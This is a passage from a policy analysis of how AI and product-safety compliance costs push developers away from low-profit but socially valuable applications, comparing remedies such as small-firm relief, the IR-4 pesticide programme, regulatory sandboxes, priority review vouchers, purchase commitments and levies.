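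Some compliance costs will be hard to automate. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* expects AI to take over much of the testing, reporting and tracking of legal changes, but not physical security, compulsory waiting periods or tasks that require human judgment. Clinical studies combine several of these obstacles, since researchers must recruit patients and follow them over time. Outside assessors also have to be paid. Even if AI did everything else for free, the top estimate of compliance costs for a company's first high-risk product, €401,450, would fall by only 72%.

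Automating compliance work could itself divert some development. The developer of a credit-scoring tool can do most of its testing on existing loan records, while the developer of an X-ray tool may need a new study and an outside assessor. If AI cuts compliance costs by 70% for the credit-scoring tool and 20% for the X-ray tool, both developers will be better off, but the credit-scoring tool will become relatively more attractive. A team that can take on only one project may then choose credit scoring.

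### Chatbots in place of missing applications

A rule may remove a specialised application, but a general chatbot can do some of the same work. A specialised reading tutor might once have been the only source of patient, individual practice for a child with dyslexia, but the child's parents can now ask a chatbot to provide it. This reduces the social loss when a specialised product disappears, but it also reduces the return on that product, as Woebot's developer may have found.

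Application A had a social value of 12 and cost 1 to develop. If its users can get a value of 9 from a chatbot they already have, they lose 3 without A, and society loses only 2 because the development cost is saved. But if the chatbot is so unreliable at this task that using it leaves them 2 worse off than having no help, users lose 14 and society loses 13, more than if no substitute existed. Counting missing applications or surveying only how many people use chatbots can't distinguish between these cases.

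Perhaps no one has checked the chatbot for the task it is being used for. American laws on frontier developers focus on catastrophic risks, so a model could meet all their requirements and still misread X-rays. The European draft would treat a general chatbot as high-risk if its maker promoted it for listed uses, but the maker could avoid this by consistently excluding those uses. Some people will use the chatbot for them anyway. The Act's duties on users cover only professional use, so they don't stop a patient from uploading a scan at home.

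A rule on specialised products can therefore move users from a product that would have been tested to an untested one. This is most likely where people choose and pay for their own tools, as in mental health, where uninsured Americans already use AI more than insured ones. It is less likely in hospitals and schools. For example, a school that adopted a chatbot to set final grades could take on the provider's duties itself, so it has a reason to buy a product that already complies.

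Tighter rules on chatbots would reduce this problem, but they could also remove the free help that many people rely on. Whether they are worth adopting depends on how reliable chatbots are at each task compared with the products they replace, and on whether users can tell when an answer is wrong. Parents can probably tell when a reading exercise is too hard, for example, but few patients could tell that a chatbot had missed a tumour.

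### What developers build without safety rules

Critics of AI rules can make a strong case from the evidence on devices and apps. When the cost of entry falls, many new developers appear, and nobody can predict which of their products will matter most. As software becomes cheaper to build, many more developers will enter, and a compliance cost that seemed modest for a $1 million project could stop most of them. Bonefeld-Dahl argues that there is no evidence of harm to justify tight oversight of AI in the companies she describes. If she is right, the rules would give users little in return for the products they lose.

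The evidence that this is already happening to AI is weaker. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) reviewed 45 articles and identified excessive burdens on smaller companies as one of three main problems. It also warned about the opposite failure, in which organisations use biased or untested algorithms to make important decisions. Most of the reviewed work consists of case studies and policy analysis, so it shows that the concern is common but not how many products developers have dropped.

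Supporters of rules can reply that an unregulated market also steers developers, often toward the wrong applications. Suppose a team can build either a hiring tool with a return of 5 or a clinic tool with a return of 1.1, and each costs 1 to develop. The hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified people, which costs them 6 in total. The team doesn't pay for this, so it builds the hiring tool for a profit of 4. If it had to compensate the applicants, the hiring tool would lose 2, and the team would build the clinic tool for a profit of 0.1.

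A fixed compliance cost doesn't correct the team's choice. If both tools need a check that costs 0.4, the hiring tool still earns 3.6 and the clinic tool now loses 0.3. The check helps only if it leads the team to remove the hiring tool's bias. If that costs another 0.5, the tool still earns 3.1 and society avoids a harm of 6. This is probably well worth the cost, but the clinic still has no tool. A safety rule can therefore be good overall and still divert development from a valuable use.

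In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation because clear requirements reduce uncertainty, while uncertain liability can paralyse developers. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But both companies also benefited from subsidies, and much of the research he draws on concerns pollution rules. A polluter can often reduce what it owes by polluting less, but the developer of a harmless AI product still has to pay to prove it is harmless. Evidence from pollution rules therefore better supports making developers pay for the harm they do than imposing the same entry cost on every product.

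## Policy designs that protect low-profit, high-value uses

A government can help rural clinics get their X-ray tool without abandoning the check. A developer needs a return that covers both development and compliance costs, so a policy can lower the compliance cost, make someone else pay it, or raise the return. Choosing which products to help is the hard part, because officials can't observe a future product's return or social value. They use something easier to measure, such as the number of employees or patients, and every such measure misses some products that need help.

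### Relief for small companies

The EU's main protection for small AI developers depends on company size. In July 2026 it extended several measures for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are companies that have outgrown the smaller category but have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet up to €129 million. They can use simplified technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept, and a quality management system proportionate to their size. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes and their own caps on fines.

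Extending the simpler rules to small mid-caps lowers their compliance costs only slightly. The European Commission expected the simpler paperwork to save a small mid-cap €2,000 per high-risk system, about 7% of the €29,277 that compliance might cost. At a 20% margin, the sales needed to recover the cost would fall from about €146,000 to €136,000. The lighter quality system could save more, but a company with several hundred employees probably has one already. The app developers' association ACT (2026), which lobbied for the extension, points out that later deadlines don't reduce the eventual cost and warns of a shortage of outside assessors, which simpler procedures won't fix.

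Compliance relief based on company size can miss valuable products, because size is a poor guide to a product's value. It would help a start-up with 20 employees that sells hiring software to large banks, but not a huge device maker that drops a product for infants because so few hospitals buy it. Medtronic and Edwards, which both withdrew heart balloons for newborns in Europe, are far too large to qualify.

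Partial relief also favours products that nearly pay for themselves. In the earlier worked example, halving the cost of the check from 0.4 to 0.2 would make application B (return 1.3) profitable, but not application A (return 1.1). A is worth eight times as much to society, but its developer could only afford a check costing at most 0.1.

More generous relief would save A, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to stay small. Many French labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more companies just below that size than just above it. The current AI thresholds probably won't have much of this effect. No European company would turn away customers to save €2,000 per system. New York's early bill would have cost a developer so little, even at the revenue threshold, that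 holding revenue down to avoid it would have made no sense.

Exempt products can still do harm. A few people can write software that millions use, so a company's number of employees is a poor guide to how many people a fault would affect. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would have partly addressed this problem by counting the people whose data a company holds. The EU limits the risk of harm by simplifying small companies' paperwork without exempting their products from testing. A full exemption would be more dangerous, especially since lawsuits are least effective at deterring companies with few assets.

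### A lighter standard for rare conditions

Relief can instead depend on the use. The FDA's humanitarian device exemption, which Congress created in 1990, covers devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 Americans a year. The maker must show that the device doesn't pose an unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk, but it doesn't have to prove that the device works. Waiving that proof can remove the largest part of C. A trial large enough to prove effectiveness may be impossible for a condition with a few hundred patients.

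Few companies have used the FDA's humanitarian device exemption. The agency has approved fewer than 100 devices under it since the late 1990s, or roughly three a year, whereas about 800 treatments for rare diseases are on the market. The comparison is rough because some devices for rare conditions go through the ordinary 510(k) route. One likely reason for the low uptake is that Congress lowered the cost of approval but also limited profits. The maker may generally charge only enough to cover research, production and distribution, so its successes can't pay for its failures. Congress later allowed profits on devices for children and on some for adults, up to a yearly limit on the number sold.

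Doctors also know less about these devices, and insurers may hesitate to pay for them without proof that they work. Grennan and Town's stent study found that such uncertainty is harmful when a device is new and risky. The exemption therefore makes most sense where patients would otherwise have no device.

The AI Act contains nothing similar. Its exemptions within the listed high-risk areas are for modest tasks, not small markets. The X-ray tool looks for common diseases and has a low return because the clinics are poor, so even an exemption for products with few patients wouldn't help it.

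### Publicly funded tests for minor crops

American pesticide law has a broader test that could cover such a case. EPA (2014) describes a use as minor if the crop occupies less than 300,000 acres nationally, or if the use doesn't offer enough economic incentive to support it. The second condition directly concerns private return, as the original Orphan Drug Act did.

A new pesticide costs nearly $300 million and takes eight to ten years to bring to market, according to the IR-4 Project's *NRSP4*, so manufacturers develop pesticides for widely grown crops such as maize and soybeans. By the time a lettuce grower wants to use one, the manufacturer has already paid most of the development cost. But the EPA must first set a tolerance, the largest amount of residue it allows on lettuce. This requires data from field trials and laboratory work, and sales to lettuce growers may never cover the cost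 of producing it. The US Department of Agriculture gives this as its reason for funding the IR-4 Project, which has produced such data since 1963.

Anyone except a pesticide company can ask the project to test a product on a crop. Staff and growers narrow about 400 requests to about 100, and then to the number the project can take on the following year (IR-4 Project, 2024). Researchers treat and harvest the crop, laboratories measure the residue, and the project sends the results to the EPA about 30 months after starting. If the EPA sets a tolerance, the manufacturer can add the crop to the product's label. Taxpayers thus pay most of C, while the safety standard stays the same.

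The relief is tied to the use, so even the largest pesticide company benefits when the crop is small. Officials also consider factors besides crop size. Those in EPA's *Factors for IR-4 Public Interest Finding* include a lack of effective alternatives and a lower risk than existing products. Both approximate social value better than a company's headcount does.

Congress gives the project $15 million a year. The Department of Agriculture's research service spends another $3.1 million on related work, growers and manufacturers give about $1.25 million, and state research stations contribute about $0.4 million. Universities, companies and the EPA also provide land, laboratories, materials and fee waivers worth about $15 million, which brings the total to roughly $35 million.

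From 2020 to 2023, the project's work led to an average of 282 new tolerances and 894 new registrations for food crops each year. At the current budget, that is about $39,000 per registration, including money spent on ornamental plants. The number of tolerances is an unreliable measure of output because one tolerance can cover a whole group of related crops, so a single set of trials may produce many registrations. In 2024, only 52 tolerances made 1,024 new uses possible, according to the IR-4 Project (2025).

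It is less clear how many of these uses manufacturers would have paid to test without the project. Goldner, Thro and Radin report in *Public Research and the Regulatory Review of Small-Market (Specialty) Biotechnology-Derived Crops Workshop* that the EPA was considering 24 insecticides for specialty crops in 2004, and that the project had produced data for 23 of them. Either manufacturers would not have paid for the tests, or they had learned to wait for a public body to do so. If they had learned to wait, the project would have the same problem as the orphan drug credit, which partly pays for drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

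The project's economic figures don't settle this. Michigan State University estimated that the project adds $8.97 billion a year to the American economy and contributes to more than 123,000 jobs, which the project presents as seven jobs for every $1,000 of public money. Another $1,000 wouldn't create seven more jobs. The estimate includes the effects of money being spent again elsewhere in the economy, and it probably reflects the size of the fruit and vegetable industry more than the value of an extra residue trial.

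The project's main weakness is a shortage of money. Congress raised its funding by $3.1 million in 2022 and 2023, the first increase in over 12 years, but about half of that offset a new allowance for universities' overheads. Growers have asked for $25 million a year. Crops left off the project's list have to wait, and well-organised growers may be better at getting theirs onto it. The project also can't guarantee sales abroad. If the European Union rejects a residue that the EPA allows, a grower who exports may be unable to use the product.

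### Attempts to copy the project for modified crops

At the 2004 workshop, scientists, companies and regulators discussed whether a programme like IR-4 could help developers of genetically modified fruit and vegetables. They recommended a new organisation to take such crops through approval, with a network of public laboratories to produce the data. In January 2005 the Secretary of Agriculture awarded $35,000 to draft a plan for the organisation, according to the *Small Market Biotech Crops Initiative*.

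Twenty years later, the effort is much more modest. SCRA's *Nuts & Bolts of U.S. Regulatory Dossiers for Genetically Engineered Crops* advertises the sixth in a series of training workshops that began in 2011. Training can help a university scientist avoid tests that regulators don't need, but someone still has to pay for the rest.

The science makes IR-4 hard to copy for genetically modified crops. Its pesticides have usually passed a full review for some larger crop, so the project adds only the missing residue data, but a modified strawberry has no earlier approval to build on. Pew adds that once regulators have cleared an inserted gene in maize, breeders can cross it into other varieties without another review. Breeders can't do this with many specialty crops without losing the variety's qualities, so developers have to modify each variety and get it cleared separately, often by all three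 agencies. Cost is also an obstacle, since IR-4's entire yearly budget, including donated land and laboratories, is about equal to the regulatory cost of one modified trait reported in the 2011 industry survey.

Participants at the workshop suggested that regulators evaluate a trait across a group of plants, such as leafy vegetables, instead of one insertion at a time. A single file of evidence could then serve several small crops. But for Hawaii's papaya and the plum, industry structure and market needs were bigger barriers than approval. Goldner and colleagues report that the papaya took 20 years from conception to release, of which field trials and approval took only seven.

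### Shared tests and documents for AI

For AI, the closest counterpart to IR-4's field trials would be a common test set. A public body could collect chest X-rays with confirmed diagnoses from rural clinics and run any developer's software on them. It would have to keep the scans secret so that developers couldn't train their software to recognise them, and replace old scans as equipment and diseases change.

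Suppose the collection costs €400,000 and each test costs €5,000. If 20 developers share the collection, each pays €25,000 in total. If only one developer needs it, it pays €405,000. Sharing therefore helps least when a tool is the only one for a rare disease, even though patients may need that tool most. Minor crops have the same problem, and IR-4 solves it by paying for the tests with public money rather than dividing the cost among growers.

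Shared guides and standards are a cheaper form of support to provide. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a pilot by the German network regulator that produced a guide to the high-risk requirements for AI-based medical devices. Later developers can use the guide instead of repeating the work. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission must also request technical standards that cover both the Act and product law, so that a device maker can follow one set instead of two. ACT still wants more templates and practical tools.

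If the maker of the underlying model has already documented the training data and tested for common errors, an application developer could rely on that evidence and test only what is specific to its own product. On the 2021 study's figures, an application's compliance cost would fall by about €8,130, or 28%, if the model's maker could supply all the work on training data and half the work on accuracy and robustness. The AI Act partly supports this by requiring suppliers to share information.

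The application still needs its own test, and developers would have to repeat some checks whenever the model changes. If the original test missed a fault, every application that relied on that test could have it.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A sandbox helps most when developers don't know what a rule requires. The regulator can tell a company which evidence it will accept before the company spends money on the wrong tests. This lowers the expected compliance cost and may shorten the delay before launch. The saving could be large, judging by Stern's study, in which device approvals became much faster after the FDA published guidance.

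The best evidence comes from the United Kingdom, whose financial regulator created the first sandbox in 2015. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that financial technology firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that didn't enter. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms, which would turn a 10% chance into a 15% chance. The data cover 2014 to 2019 and include a large group of comparable firms that stayed out.

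The sandbox's effect is hard to isolate because the regulator chose which firms to admit. It looked for new ideas that would benefit consumers, and investors presumably like many of the same firms. Founders who apply may also be more ambitious or better organised than those who don't. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), compares early entrants with firms that the regulator admitted later, which removes some of the difference in quality. This can't fully rule out that firms apply just when they are ready to raise money. The 2024 version also found that entrants were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

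VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* attributes the extra money that firms in a sandbox raised to lower regulatory costs and better information for investors. If investors treat admission as a seal of approval, some of that money may have moved from firms outside the sandbox to firms inside it. Capital raised is also an awkward measure of success for low-profit products, because investors fund firms they expect to make money. The results therefore don't show that a sandbox would help a lender to the poor or a supplier of rural clinics.

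The European Union's AI Act required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2026. When legislators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline by a year, only one of the 27 had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The Commission's AI Office will run an EU-level sandbox from 2028, according to the law firm CMS. A pilot project that ran from October 2025 to June 2026 could take up to 90 cases, or about three per member state.

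Under the Act, small companies generally pay nothing to enter a sandbox, and a participant that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act during the test. Afterwards it receives a report that can help it show that it complies. But the company still has to meet the full requirements when it sells the product. The developer of the X-ray tool could learn in a sandbox what kind of clinical study to run, but would still have to pay for the study.

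Applying to a sandbox and working with the regulator also take staff time, another fixed cost. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. The EU gives priority by company size, so a start-up with hiring software could get a place ahead of a large company with a tool for a rare disease. Reserving some places for products with few users and no substitute would target low-return products more directly.

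### Priority review vouchers

Lowering C can't make a product profitable if its return, R, is below F. Someone has to raise R instead. The orphan drug evidence suggests that for the smallest markets, the extra money can't depend on the number of patients.

Priority review vouchers reward companies for developing drugs for rare childhood diseases. A company that wins FDA approval for such a drug can receive a voucher that cuts the review of a different drug from ten months to six. It can use the voucher or sell it. Four more months on the market can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a drug that sells over $1 billion a year, so large companies pay high prices for vouchers. One sold for $200 million in January 2026, and prices in 2025 were around $150 million, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA seeks permanent future for rare pediatric priority review vouchers* (2026).

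The drug in the earlier example cost $90 million to develop and earned only $6 million from its 2,000 patients. A voucher worth $150 million could make it profitable, but the company gets the voucher only if the drug is approved. If the company must spend the $90 million before it knows the outcome, it needs at least a 58% chance of approval to break even on average. A start-up with no profits can also benefit, because it can sell the voucher for cash.

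By early 2026, the FDA had awarded 63 of these vouchers for drugs covering 47 diseases (Fierce Pharma, *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*, 2026). Only four of the 47 had an approved treatment before the programme began in 2012. These figures don't show that the vouchers caused the new treatments. Companies must already have been working on many of the drugs that earned the first vouchers, and advances in genetics would have produced some of the others anyway.

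Formal evaluations have been less encouraging. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the FDA's voucher programmes in 2020 and found few studies, which reported little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. *Impact of the Priority Review Voucher Program on Drug Development for Rare Pediatric Diseases* (Hwang et al., 2019) found no increase in the number of drugs entering trials, but drugs were more likely to move from the first phase of testing to the second. Vouchers may therefore do more to help existing projects continue than to encourage new ones.

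Every eligible drug earns the same voucher, whether or not its developer needed the money. Issuing more vouchers would tend to lower their price, because only a few drugs each year make enough money for a review four months faster to be worth $150 million. Vouchers also burden the FDA's reviewers, who have to work faster on drugs that may not be medically urgent.

Congress has also made the reward hard to rely on. It let the programme lapse, then renewed it on 3 February 2026, but only until 30 September 2029. A company starting research today is unlikely to win approval by then. The renewal requires the Government Accountability Office to report on the programme's effectiveness (Akin, *Congress rallies to extend rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program*, 2026), including whether each drug met an unmet need, what companies paid for vouchers and when they used them (McGuireWoods,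 2026). The report should make it easier to see how much of the money went to drugs that needed it.

No AI law uses vouchers, and they would work poorly for AI. Most developers of high-risk AI in Europe will assess their own products, so they have no review queue to skip. A voucher could have some value for products that need one of the scarce outside assessors, but few AI products earn enough in four months to make one worth close to $150 million.

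### Purchase commitments and public procurement

An advance purchase commitment raises R by promising to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In the best-known example, donors committed $1.5 billion to pay manufacturers extra for supplying poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The first vaccines were already close to completion when the donors made their offer, so the project is better evidence that a commitment can get a product to poor patients than that it can start new research.

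The same approach could work for the X-ray tool. In the earlier calculation, its developer needed 137 clinics to recover a compliance cost of €687,050 over five years. If only 60 clinics wanted the tool, the developer would recover €300,000. A health ministry could cover the remaining €387,050 by promising an extra €1,290 or so per clinic each year. It would pay only if the developer built the tool and the clinics used it. With a grant for the same amount, the ministry would lose its money if the project failed.

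That advantage for the ministry puts a burden on the developer, which has to raise the money first and trust a future government to pay. The ministry must also describe what it will buy before anyone has made it. If it asks only for accuracy on a test set, it may get software that does well on the test but slows the clinic down. If it specifies too much, it may exclude a better idea.

Ordinary public procurement is simpler because the buyer can see the finished product. Rural clinics could buy together, which would spare the developer the expense of selling to each one. But a single large buyer can also push the price down, which may leave the developer too little to cover compliance costs. Tenders also add paperwork, which favours companies that bid often. A government that wants niche products would have to judge bids on their value to patients as well as on price.

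Neither the AI Act nor the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois commit a government to buying anything. The Act affects purchasing indirectly through its 2030 deadline for older systems that public authorities use. Without extra money, authorities may respond by dropping some specialised tools that few others buy.

### Levies that pay for checks

With a levy on profits, the decision to check a product need not depend on whether its developer can pay, which is how the levy saved applications A and B in the earlier worked example. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, make a broader case for taxing AI, partly to fund oversight. They point out that auditing, monitoring and enforcement need technical staff whom governments struggle to afford. Companies already know how to file taxes, so even small ones could often meet a new tax without hiring a compliance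 team, and the levy itself would add little fixed cost.

Deciding what to tax is hard. If a government taxes AI companies' revenue, it has to decide which companies count. Electricity use is easier to measure, but a data centre may run a search engine alongside an AI model, so its total use doesn't show how much went to AI. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies could move their computing to places with lower taxes and that the burden could fall on the wrong people. They consider taxes a poor remedy for some harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy. This is a reason to use a levy to fund checks on hiring software rather than as a substitute for them.

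Free checks would also attract applications that don't deserve one. A developer might submit every half-finished idea, leaving the regulator, like IR-4, with far more requests than it could handle. A small deposit, refunded when the product passes, would discourage the weakest applications. The regulator would still have to decide which products to test first, and could give preference to those with no substitute.

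Existing AI laws use charges mainly to recover the government's own costs. New York makes large frontier developers pay a share of its scheme's running costs, and Orrick notes that the EU's AI Office can recover its costs in cases where it establishes a breach. Neither charge helps small developers pay for their own tests.

### Choosing a design

The right policy design depends on why the product isn't on the market. A regulatory sandbox doesn't help a developer that understands the rule but can't afford the required study, and reducing paperwork doesn't help if the product has too few customers.

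| Design | Failure it repairs | Main weakness | Use in AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for small companies | A small company has few products over which to spread a fixed cost | Large companies' niche products get no help | EU AI Act |
| Humanitarian device exemption | Too few patients for a full trial | Weaker evidence and limited profits | None |
| Publicly funded tests, as in IR-4 | Each small use needs data that its sales can't repay | More requests than money | None |
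| Reusable model checks | Developers repeat the same work | Each use still needs its own test | Partly, through suppliers' duty to share information |
| Regulatory sandbox | Developers don't know what the rule requires | The developer still pays for the final checks | EU AI Act, with national sandboxes due by August 2027 |
| Priority review voucher | Too few customers to cover even the development cost | The same reward for every drug, needed or not | None |
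| Purchase commitment or procurement | Users who would benefit can't pay enough | The buyer must judge value and keep its promise | None |
| Levy that funds checks | A product can repay its development but not its check | Hard to define the tax base and to ration free checks | New York and the EU recover only some of their own costs |
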